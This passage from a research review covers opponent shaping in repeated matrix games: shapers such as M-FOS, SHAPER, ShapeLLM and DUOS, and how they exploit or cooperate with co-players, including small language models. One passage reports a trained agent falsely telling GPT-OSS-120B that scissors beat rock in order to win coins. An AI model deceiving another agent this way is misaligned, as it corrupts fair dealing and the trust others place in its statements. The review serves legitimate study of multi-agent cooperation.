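Every episode has exactly 100 rounds. Players who know which round is last should defect in it, because no future reward depends on their move. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same holds for every earlier round, so defecting throughout is the only equilibrium outcome.

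Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperation in the early rounds can be rational if a player might be facing someone who reciprocates. Even a selfish player may then want to be mistaken for a reciprocator. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model experimentally and found that it appeared to predict behavior well.

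The random policies in the mixed pool create the same kind of uncertainty, because a few of them reciprocate. Taking them out or revealing who the partner is removes that uncertainty. The reputation model would therefore also predict defection in both ablations, so these ablations cannot distinguish it from mutual extortion. The two accounts overlap, since in both an agent cooperates partly to influence what its partner will do later, but Kreps and colleagues' model does not require a history of extortion.

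Play near the end of an episode could help tell them apart. Agents concerned only with reputation should stop cooperating as the last round approaches. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but they do not discuss the final rounds. Ending episodes at random times would remove the known last round, so any cooperation that remained could not depend on it.

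### Similar agents and self-prediction

PPI's network predicts the agent's own moves together with its partner's, so the agent might also take its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. PPI grew out of a theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) about agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such agents can reason this way, so two identical copies could cooperate even in a single round, where neither can reward or punish the other.

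This is unlikely to be the main cause of cooperation. A2C agents do not predict their own moves in this way, yet they also cooperated in the mixed pool. PPI agents trained without random policies were presumably just as similar to each other, and they defected. Similarity could still have helped PPI agents keep cooperating once they had started, and might partly explain why PPI pairs were more stable than A2C pairs.

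Weis and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, PPI training has stable points at which no small change to any agent's network would improve its predictions. The theorem does not show that agents cooperate at those points. A network that perfectly predicts the games it plays can still be wrong about moves the agent never makes, so two agents could keep defecting because neither has evidence of what would happen if it cooperated.

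### Other games and later work

The ablations are strong evidence that A2C agents in this setup needed both the random policies and the hidden identities. They are weaker evidence about how much variety a pool needs, because the published results cover only pools where half the policies are random or none are. Variety alone would probably not be enough, because if every random partner ignored the agent's moves, defecting would always be the best reply and the agent would have nothing to infer.

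It is also unclear how to build a suitable pool for a larger game. Five random numbers define a usable partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but a randomly initialised network in CleanUp-lite would rarely clean the river or pick apples except by chance. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to foundation models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. However, such models may often have information about who their partner is, and in this experiment a label identifying the partner was enough to end cooperation.

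Later work in 2026 has discussed the method more than tested it. *Attention as Natural Gradient*, a position paper for ICML, proposes that transformers infer a partner's strategy by updating probabilities over typical opponents, with each attention layer performing one update step. That could explain how larger models adapt, but the agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments were recurrent networks without attention layers. Lee and colleagues group the method with SHAPER and COALA-PG because all three store what they learn about adapting in a network that must be retrained for each new game. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-run of the mixed-pool experiment or its ablations.

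## Language models as shapers

The shapers in the earlier experiments were small networks that learned each game from scratch. A language model receives the game as text and already has tendencies from its earlier training, including some tendency to cooperate. In late 2025, two groups published shaping experiments with such models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that a meta-learned shaper, ShapeLLM, exploited naive learners almost completely after training against them. The other group trained a different kind of shaper against copies of itself, and most pairs cooperated.

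### Putting the game into a prompt

Both players in the ShapeLLM experiments were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. The prompt listed the two moves and the payoffs for each outcome without naming the game. Each player had to reply with one letter, such as C or D in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that replied with anything else got one point less than the worst payoff in the game.

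The naive learner's prompt also includes both players' moves in the previous round. The shaper's prompt adds a running count of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred since the meta-episode began. In Khan and colleagues' terms, the last round is the history and the counts are the context, so the prompt replaces SHAPER's recurrent memory. The counts keep the prompt short but omit the order of events, so the shaper can't tell from a single prompt whether its co-player defected mostly at the start or has only just begun defecting.

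A meta-episode consists of five inner episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. Both players learn with PPO, but the naive learner updates after every inner episode and the shaper only after the fifth. This horizon is short compared with the 100 inner episodes that M-FOS had in the matrix games.

M-FOS and SHAPER trained with a new learner in every meta-episode, but a ShapeLLM agent appears to train with the same one throughout. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe initialising both players once, at the start of training, and they scored each pair over 100 games after training. The scores therefore measure the outcome of one long joint run, not how well the finished shaper could steer a learner it had never encountered.

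### Near-total exploitation

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0 here. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Scores are per-round averages over five training runs, or ten for two naive learners in Chicken, and exclude illegal moves, which were at most 2% of the total.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
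|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The prisoner's dilemma scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the learner in more than 99%. The shaper's normalised score was 1.48, just below the temptation payoff of 1.5, and the learner's was −0.45. A fixed extortionate policy could not have earned more than about 3.67 before normalisation, because a co-player left with less than 1 would do better by defecting.

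These payoffs also make the learner easier to shape than in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by one point, but it raises the other player's by three instead of two. Without discounting, the learner gains by cooperating if doing so makes the shaper at least 34 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return.

During training, the shaper's cooperation rate started high and fell sharply, then levelled off at a rate that kept the learner cooperating, and finally declined slowly until the shaper was defecting nearly all the time. The first two phases look like a search for the lowest rate the learner would accept. By the end, the shaper was cooperating too little to make cooperation worthwhile for the learner, which would have earned at least ten times as much by always defecting.

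Like SHAPER's co-player in the matrix game, the learner probably didn't discover this because it had almost stopped defecting. Each of its updates used 100 rounds of play, and at its final cooperation rate those rounds would contain at most one defection.

In Chicken, when two naive learners played each other, one ended up going straight and the other swerved in every run. Their average of 2.00 comes from each player winning about half the runs, not from both swerving. Against a naive learner, the shaper won every time. It stopped swerving early in training, before the learner had settled on a policy, and the learner's best reply was then to swerve.

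The most striking score was the 0.99 per round in matching pennies, where M-FOS had won only 0.20 from its naive learner. Part of that score may reflect the two players' learning rates, which favored the shaper. With the usual settings, naive learners settled on predictable play instead of randomising, so the researchers cut the learners' rate to a tenth of its usual value. The shaper's rate was then more than twice the learner's, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it was only a tenth of the learner's.

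### Games in which both players gained

Two further experiments tested whether a shaper could help its co-player as well as itself.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt the stag get 4 each, and two who hunt hares get 1 each. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares. When a shaper played a naive learner, every run ended with both hunting the stag. The players' interests don't conflict at that outcome, so the shaper only had to lead the learner there and had no reason to exploit it afterwards.

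The modified prisoner's dilemma raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged. The learner still had the usual incentive to defect, but it learned to cooperate anyway. The shaper no longer faced a dilemma, because it now earned more by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting one. The experiment shows that a shaper with an incentive to sustain mutual cooperation can lead a self-interested learner to cooperate too. With the ordinary payoffs, the same method led the shaper to exploit the learner.

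Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating while the learner defects. Under this reward, the shaper gets 4 points when it cooperates with a defecting learner and only 2 when it punishes the learner by defecting too. Punishment therefore lowers the shaper's reward, but the learner has little reason to cooperate without it.

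### What the controls rule out

The shaper sees more than the naive learner does, so its success might have come from the extra information alone. To test this, the researchers had two naive learners play each other and gave one a count of the outcomes so far, reset after each inner episode. The count didn't improve that learner's score in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players still scored 1.00, or in matching pennies.

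In Chicken, the better-informed learner scored 2.60 to its co-player's 1.38, but this advantage came from the letters used for the moves. Before any training, the model can be much more likely to choose one letter than another. With S for swerve and G for go straight, the informed learner went straight while its co-player swerved in 40% of early rounds. When the co-player's letters changed to N and M, the co-player had the early advantage instead, and the informed learner lost every run, 1.00 to 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent trained against a co-player with those letters scored 2.99.

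The researchers then used this sensitivity to letters to create different co-players. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for ones that made the untrained model choose a given move about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers trained against these co-players scored between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies, and between 2.95 and 3.00 in Chicken. When the co-player started out less cooperative, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it.

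The prisoner's dilemma learners were less varied than those targets suggest. Even the least cooperative one had a 75% chance of cooperating again after it had cooperated and the shaper had defected, and the other two had an almost 90% chance. All three therefore tended to forgive exploitation at first, and a learner that started out retaliating would have been a harder test.

Changing the prompt made more difference. When it showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper scored 3.50 and the learner 0.53, so the shaper still exploited the learner, but clearly less. Listing the moves in reverse order made both models choose the first-listed action of the original game, such as cooperating or swerving, in about 99% of early rounds. Some runs then never tried anything else, so the researchers added a temporary reward for varied play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The shaper then scored 3.99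 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken it averaged 2.77, because both players kept swerving in one of the five runs.

These results show that the method can exploit many different co-players, but the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings from case to case. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the limit on how far one update could move the shaper's policy ranged from 0.00001 to the standard 0.2. They made some of these changes to prevent training failures. Early in training, the shaper's poor predictions of its future reward could dominate learning, and some agents then learned to give illegal replies because that made their reward easier to predict.

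None of the controls gave a naive learner the shaper's learning rate and update limit, so they do not fully separate the effect of shaping from that of different learning speeds. According to a third-party summary of the version presented at ICLR 2026, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a more direct test found that shaping in the prisoner's dilemma failed when the shaper lost its record of earlier inner episodes. Shaping also reportedly worked with a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but the summary gives no scores for either test.

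Garcia Segura and colleagues reported matches only between a shaper and a naive learner or between two naive learners, so their experiments don't show how two ShapeLLM agents would play against each other.

### Shapers trained against their own copies

The closest evidence on how language-model shapers treat each other comes from a method that is not meta-learned. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied Advantage Alignment, the method that trained agents to preserve the apples in Commons Harvest, to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent played half of its training games against its current self and half against an earlier version. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent plays from its own observations.

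Without the shaping term, two agents trained this way ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and scored 1.0 each on the 5/3/1/0 scale. With the term, they averaged 2.96 (0.98 normalised). Agents trained with it played much like tit-for-tat, cooperating with a fixed cooperator and losing only the first round to a fixed defector. Games lasted ten rounds, but the researchers saw no difference when training on games of random length, so the agents' cooperation probably did not depend on a known last round.

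The other two games involve dividing items that the players value differently. Each player states how much it wants to keep, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players share in proportion to their claims. Both do best in the long run if each item goes to whoever values it more, but in any single round a player gains by claiming everything. In Split No-Comm, the values are public. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each before making their claims.

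The table gives average payoffs per round over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, "cooperator" and "defector" are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator is a model trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defector is a naive learner trained on its own reward.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Shaper and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
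| Shaper and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The shaper exploited unconditional cooperators and lost little to defectors. Against a copy of itself, it achieved on average about three fifths of the possible improvement over mutual greed in both games. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greed, and if those pairs scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. Two runs also stayed greedy in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues traced the failures to a growing numerical mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software that trained the model on them, which eventually garbled the model's language.

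The agents benefited from playing earlier versions of themselves in only one of the three games, Split No-Comm. Without those opponents, their score there fell from 111 to 83, about the level of mutual greed, while their scores in the other two games hardly changed. Without the shaping term, agents that played earlier versions of themselves did not learn to cooperate in any game. A greedy agent's earlier versions may include very few that reward cooperation, unlike the random policies in the Google experiment.

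In a further Trust-and-Split test, closer to the ShapeLLM experiments, the researchers froze the trained shapers and trained a new naive learner against each of them. The learners could not exploit the shapers and learned to cooperate. The same kind of learner did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning and no shaping training. The learner sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and let the learner have the coins.

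Piche and colleagues always paired an agent with a copy from the same training run, so the self-play results do not show how shapers from different runs would treat each other. The method may also need retuning for other models. When the researchers trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's replies became malformed.

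## The 2026 tournament of shapers across five games

The language-model shapers that learned to cooperate had trained with their own copies, but in a tournament that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, most agents met co-players they had never trained with. Nine methods played up to five games: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. Shapers that had trained only against naive learners mostly defected against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and crashed in Chicken. DUOS, a new method that had trained partly with copies of itself, had the best overall score and cooperated with its copies.

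### Entrants and rules

In the four matrix games, each meta-episode had 50 inner episodes of 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues trained several versions of each meta-learned shaper from different random seeds, and every pairing of versions played 128 meta-episodes. In the Coin Game, a meta-episode had 16 inner episodes of 16 steps, and each trained method had three versions.

| Entrant | Training partners | Versions (matrix games) | Information available in the matrix games |
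|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Copies, naive learners, fixed strategies, exploiters | 5 | Its own payoffs and the last inner episode |
| M-FOS | Naive learners | 5 | Both players' last policies |
| M-FOS-H | Naive learners | 5 | Its own last policy and the moves of the last inner episode |
| SHAPER | Naive learners | 3 | Everything it has observed in the meta-episode |
| COALA-PG | Naive learners | 5 | Everything it has observed in the meta-episode |
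| LOLA-OM, POLA-OM | None | – | Observed moves and both players' payoffs |
| Reciprocator | None | – | The co-player's last policy and payoffs, plus practice games |
| Naive learner | None | – | The co-player's last policy |

LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates its co-player's policy from observed moves. POLA-OM does the same for POLA, a later version of LOLA whose updates don't depend on how the policy is parameterised. Reciprocator, from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), learns from an extra reward tied to its co-player's returns. Before each update, Reciprocator could play 2,048 unscored practice episodes against the co-player's last policy.

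Access to the co-player's policy was less useful against SHAPER and COALA-PG. These two can base their moves on a long history, so M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner received only a memory-one approximation of their policies.

DUOS, M-FOS, SHAPER and the naive learner played all five games. COALA-PG played only the prisoner's dilemma, because Lee and colleagues had failed to reproduce its mixed-pool training. They also noted that SHAPER did worse than expected in the prisoner's dilemma and that M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than in its own paper. Reciprocator passed its prisoner's dilemma check with its released code but not with the formula in its paper.

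Lee and colleagues excluded two methods that failed their checks. Advantage Alignment, the method behind the cooperation in Commons Harvest and between language models, did not reproduce its published prisoner's dilemma policy in any of six attempts. Its developers had released no code for that experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it. LOQA, a related method that shapes through estimates of the co-player's future rewards, succeeded in one of three attempts with its paper's settings and in none with the settings in its code.

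An entrant's score in each game was its average payoff against all the other entrants. Matches between copies counted separately.

### DUOS, a learned learning rule

M-FOS outputs its next policy directly, and SHAPER stores what it has learned in a recurrent memory. DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) instead uses a trained network as its learning rule. It starts every meta-episode with a new random policy, and the network updates that policy after each inner episode.

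In the matrix games, DUOS uses a memory-one policy, so it has a probability of cooperating for each of five states. For each state s, the network receives how often the state occurred, how often the co-player cooperated in it, DUOS's own probability of cooperating and its average reward. It also has a memory of earlier inner episodes. Its output yₛ changes the log-odds of cooperating:

log(pₛ / (1 − pₛ)) ← log(pₛ / (1 − pₛ)) + yₛ, with yₛ between −1 and 1

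Because yₛ is limited, DUOS can't switch abruptly between reciprocity and defection the way M-FOS does. One update can raise a probability from 50% to at most 73%, and going from 95% to 5% takes at least six updates.

Lee and colleagues trained the network on meta-episodes of 100 inner episodes. They added random noise to its outputs and reinforced changes that led to higher later payoffs than in other runs from the same starting policies. The training objective rewarded high payoffs early in the meta-episode as well as over its full length, so the rule had to learn quickly.

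The first stage of training gave 40% of the weight to matches between copies, 40% to matches against naive learners, and 10% each to matches against co-players that almost always cooperated and co-players that almost always defected. A second stage added exploiters, which were agents trained to beat the current rule. The weights then became 30% for copies, 25% for naive learners, 30% for exploiters and 15% for a wider set of mostly fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat.

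### Shapers that expect the other to give in

The prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the normalised scores, mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. All scores are averages over the whole meta-episode.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.44 and 0.04 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.27 and 0.29 |
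| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.48 and −0.05 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| M-FOS and LOLA-OM | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.33 and 0.27 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.37 and 0.50 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 | 0.47 and 0.57 |
| DUOS and LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 | 0.79 and 0.88 |
| DUOS and its copy | 2.93 | 2.93 | 0.97 each |

M-FOS and SHAPER each exploited the naive learner but earned little against each other. Together they averaged 2.77 points per round. A round adds 2 points if both defect, 5 if one does and 6 if neither does, so both defected in between 74% and 81% of rounds. M-FOS and its variant M-FOS-H did even worse against each other, averaging 1.05 and 1.04, which means both defected in about 97% of rounds. Neither side averaged more than 1.42 in any of the six pairings among M-FOS, M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG.

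We would expect this from the theory of extortion. Naive learners give in to extortion, so a shaper trained against them never learns what to do when its demands fail. When two such shapers meet, each keeps demanding more than the other will give. Their parameters are frozen, so they can't learn from one failed meta-episode before the next either.

The match between M-FOS and LOLA-OM shows how much training partners matter. When Lu and colleagues used PPO to train M-FOS against LOLA, the two cooperated in nearly every round. The M-FOS agents in the tournament also trained with PPO, but only against naive learners. When they met LOLA-OM, they earned about a third of the gains from cooperation. LOLA-OM's fitted model of its co-player could also explain some of the difference.

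Even training against naive learners did not always prepare a shaper for the tournament's naive learner. COALA-PG earned only 2.02 against it, and the learner earned 1.93. COALA-PG had trained against neural networks that learned slowly from sampled play, whereas the tournament's learner followed an exact gradient. DUOS did much better against an unfamiliar learner. The tournament's learner took steps at least two and a half times as large as any in DUOS's training, but DUOS still exploited it slightly more than M-FOS did, even though M-FOS had trained against that exact learning rule.

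DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma with an average score of 2.18, ahead of LOLA-OM with 1.96, SHAPER with 1.94 and M-FOS with 1.91. The ranking is by points, so DUOS could come first despite scoring less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. It scored more against M-FOS and SHAPER than any other entrant did, although both outscored it in those matches.

DUOS's first place also doesn't depend on exploiting the naive learner. Leaving out every match against that learner lowers its average to 1.93, still ahead of LOLA-OM's 1.83. M-FOS drops to 1.63 and from fourth place to fifth, behind Reciprocator.

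### Freezing the final policy

At the end of the meta-episode against the naive learner, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. DUOS may have produced this result with a single policy that makes a learner cooperate, or by changing its policy as the learner adapted.

Lee and colleagues took DUOS's final policy from each meta-episode and played it from the first inner episode onwards against the same learner with the same starting policy.

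| | DUOS adapting | Final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last inner episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff in the last inner episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's average payoff | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's average payoff | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy was too harsh to bring about cooperation by itself, and it earned so much only because DUOS's earlier policies had already made the learner cooperative. A fixed extortionate policy also cannot fully explain the scores, because on this payoff scale it can earn at most about 4.33 and leaves its co-player with at least 1 in the long run. DUOS exceeded that maximum in the last inner episode, and the learner averaged less than 1 over the whole meta-episode.

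The control alone does not show that DUOS was responding to the learner, because a fixed timetable that rewarded cooperation for the first 20 inner episodes and then exploited it might produce a similar result. Replaying DUOS's whole sequence of policies against a different learner would test this. However, when DUOS played a copy of itself, it began in the same way but ended up cooperating in nearly every round, which is evidence against a timetable.

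### Training against exploiters

The second training stage was meant to make DUOS harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, Lee and colleagues froze the learning rule and trained a new exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own, an advantage no tournament entrant had. DUOS then trained for another 200 steps against a mixture that included the exploiters found so far.

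To measure the effect of the second stage, the researchers trained one new exploiter against the rule from before that stage and another against the final rule. They compared each exploiter's payoff with what a baseline strategy earned against the same rule, using random play as the baseline in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Before the second stage | After |
|---|---|---|
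| Exploiter's advantage in matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 |
| Exploiter's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Matching pennies pairings won | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average score in the prisoner's dilemma | 2.16 | 2.18 |

The improvement in matching pennies was clear, and all ten trained rules became harder to exploit. Before the second stage, DUOS lost to M-FOS, M-FOS-H and SHAPER. Afterwards it beat all three, though its margin over M-FOS-H and SHAPER was only about 0.02 points per round. SHAPER still won the matching pennies tournament because it took more from the other entrants, and DUOS came second.

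In the prisoner's dilemma, neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance. DUOS had already reached most of its score after training with copies, naive learners and two fixed strategies.

Besides exploiters, the second stage added naive learners with varied step sizes, a wider range of other strategies, and 1,200 training steps on top of the original 800. Training a rule for the same time without exploiters would show how much of the improvement came from them.

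### Copies that crash and copies that coordinate

Lee and colleagues also scored each method against a copy from the same training run. The scores below use their own scale, on which the best tournament entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The last row shows M-FOS agents trained in pairs on Lu and colleagues' schedule. These agents did not enter the tournament, so they can score above 1.

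| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Naive learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS trained in pairs | 1.03 | – | – | 1.25 |

M-FOS and SHAPER scored highest in Stag Hunt and lowest in Chicken. Both had trained only against naive learners in each game, so the difference comes from what they learned to do under each game's payoffs.

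In Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4 points and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. A naive learner facing a driver who always goes straight does best to swerve, so shapers learn to go straight every time. M-FOS earned 3.91 per round from the naive learner this way, and SHAPER earned 3.92. When the two played each other, M-FOS averaged 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26, which means they crashed in about 94% of rounds, although either could have gotten 1 instead of 0 by swerving.

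In Stag Hunt, each player earns 4 points, the highest payoff in the game, when both hunt the stag. A shaper therefore has nothing to gain by exploiting a learner that hunts the stag, and only has to make hunting the stag the learner's best choice. A learner that hunts the stag alone gets nothing, so the shaper has to hunt it reliably too. Shapers learn to do this, which is also the right way to play with each other. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 3.97 each when they met. Two naive learners did much worse because neither could rely on the other at the start.

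The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict as Chicken, since a shaper earns more from a cooperative learner by defecting than by cooperating. But players who both defect still get 1 point each, so mutual defection is less harmful than a crash in Chicken. Two copies of M-FOS scored slightly less than two naive learners, which usually defect too.

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS on Chicken and Stag Hunt, which it had not trained on, by giving it the new payoffs and leaving the learning rule from the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Two copies playing each other averaged 2.92 in Chicken, where always swerving would have given them 3, and 3.79 in Stag Hunt.

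### To yield or to crash

The same rule was less successful in Chicken against M-FOS and SHAPER. DUOS kept going straight and earned only 0.11 and 0.07 points per round, while the naive learner swerved and earned 0.98 against each. DUOS may have treated going straight as defection and responded by going straight too, which is a good response in the prisoner's dilemma but not against an opponent that never swerves.

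Lee and colleagues then trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself and entered it in the tournament in place of the original. This comparison leaves out SHAPER, which they had added to Chicken only after computing the first scores.

| | Rule from the prisoner's dilemma | Rule trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Rank among six entrants | 1 | 3 |
| DUOS's score against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
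| M-FOS's score against DUOS | 0.30 | 3.87 |
| Score against its copy | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Advantage of a new exploiter | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The Chicken-trained rule learned to swerve against M-FOS. Swerving raised the rule's own score by nearly 0.9 points per round, but it raised M-FOS's score by more than 3.5 points, so DUOS fell in the ranking even though it earned more.

The Chicken-trained rule also became far easier to exploit. When the other driver swerves, a driver can gain at most one point by going straight instead of swerving too, so the new exploiter's advantage of 0.89 means that the rule almost always swerved. The exploiter gained almost nothing against the original rule, because going straight led to a crash.

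Which rule is better depends on whether the co-player can change. Refusing to yield to the tournament's M-FOS agents only lowers DUOS's payoff, because their training is over and they keep going straight. A co-player that is still training could learn to swerve in response. DUOS therefore scores higher in the tournament by yielding to frozen agents, but does better on the exploiter test by resisting.

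Adding SHAPER later had a large effect on the Chicken results. DUOS's average fell from 1.81 to 1.52 and its rank from first to third, while the naive learner rose from fourth to second. On Lee and colleagues' scale from worst to best entrant, the naive learner's Chicken score rose from 0.20 to 0.87, although its average payoff fell. With SHAPER included, all seven averages lay between 1.34 and 1.56, so the scale magnified small differences. DUOS still had the best average over all five games, at 0.82, compared with 0.71 for SHAPER and 0.61 for M-FOS.

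### Crediting copies with the average payoff

DUOS had strong results with copies of itself, but its training may have built in the cooperation that the tournament then measured, because each copy received credit for the average of both payoffs.

Lee and colleagues answer that in a symmetric game, where both players face the same choices and payoffs, two copies have the same expected payoff. The average is therefore an unbiased measure of what one copy can expect when both use the same rule. If U(η, η′) is the expected payoff of an agent with rule η against one with rule η′, training with copies follows the gradient

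d/dη U(η, η) = ∂₁U(η, η) + ∂₂U(η, η)

The first term is the effect of changing the agent's own rule while the other copy's rule stays fixed. The second is the effect of the other copy making the same change. If each copy had received credit only for its own payoff, DUOS's training method would have followed the first term alone. Meulemans and colleagues used that kind of gradient between shapers, and it led to mutual defection when there were no naive learners in the pool.

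A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the second term. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players cooperate with probability p. Each then expects 1 + 3p − p² points, which increases as p rises to 1. But if only one player raises its probability of cooperating, its expected score falls at a rate of 1 + p. With shared credit, copies would learn to cooperate even in a single round, where neither can reward or punish the other.

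The average is therefore a sensible measure for copies, but the reply does not remove the objection. Lee and colleagues themselves call the result a common-interest objective. The argument also fails in asymmetric games, where maximising the average could mean sacrificing the player in one role to benefit the other.

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, had already proved the same equivalence for symmetric games. They also warned that agents trained only on shared rewards always cooperate, which gives a selfish co-player no reason to cooperate. Their method combined self-play with training against a "detective", a selfish co-player that approximates the best response to the agent's policy. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with both learned tit-for-tat. Agents trained only against the detective learned to defect first and then copy the other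 player, so two of them would defect in every round. In these experiments, self-play taught the agents to cooperate first, and training against the detective taught them to punish defection.

Naive learners and defectors probably serve the same purpose in DUOS's training as the detective. The results support this, since DUOS does not cooperate unconditionally. It exploited the naive learner, and M-FOS averaged only 2.00 against it, far less than it could have earned against an opponent that always cooperated. Even an exploiter trained against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma earned only 0.078 more per round than tit-for-tat did.

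DUOS also cooperated with versions of itself from separate training runs, so cooperation didn't depend on meeting an identical rule. Across these matches and those between exact copies, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. However, every version came from the same training recipe, including the shared credit. DUOS earned much less with M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained differently.

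*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) bases a learning method on the idea behind shared credit. Its agents look for the action they would want everyone to take, which economists call a Kantian equilibrium. Each agent updates its estimates only after rounds in which all agents chose the same action, so it never learns what it could gain by exploiting the others. Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and in a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. DUOS avoids this weakness by also training against other kinds of co-player.

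Lee and colleagues always included copies of DUOS in its training and had the copies share credit for their payoffs, so their results can't separate the effect of the learning rule from the effects of training partners and shared credit. M-FOS provides the clearest evidence that partners matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.01 with its copy when trained only against naive learners. When it trained first with naive learners and then with another M-FOS agent, it scored 1.03 with that partner, slightly better than DUOS, even though each agent received credit only for its own payoff. Shared credit is therefore not necessary for shapers to cooperate, at least when they train together. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* also found that changing the training pool could turn cooperation into defection, with no shared credit involved.

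### Copies only, and the Coin Game

After seeing the self-play results, Lee and colleagues trained another version of DUOS only with copies of itself. It reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, always within 12 inner episodes of starting from random policies. They did not enter this version in the tournament or test it against exploiters. None of its training partners would have exploited unconditional cooperation, so it may have learned to cooperate without learning to defend itself.

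The Coin Game has too many situations for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues gave it a more limited rule. DUOS starts with the update from REINFORCE, a basic learning method that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. It then multiplies each part of that update by a number between −1 and 1, which can weaken or reverse it. The number depends on which coin each player last collected.

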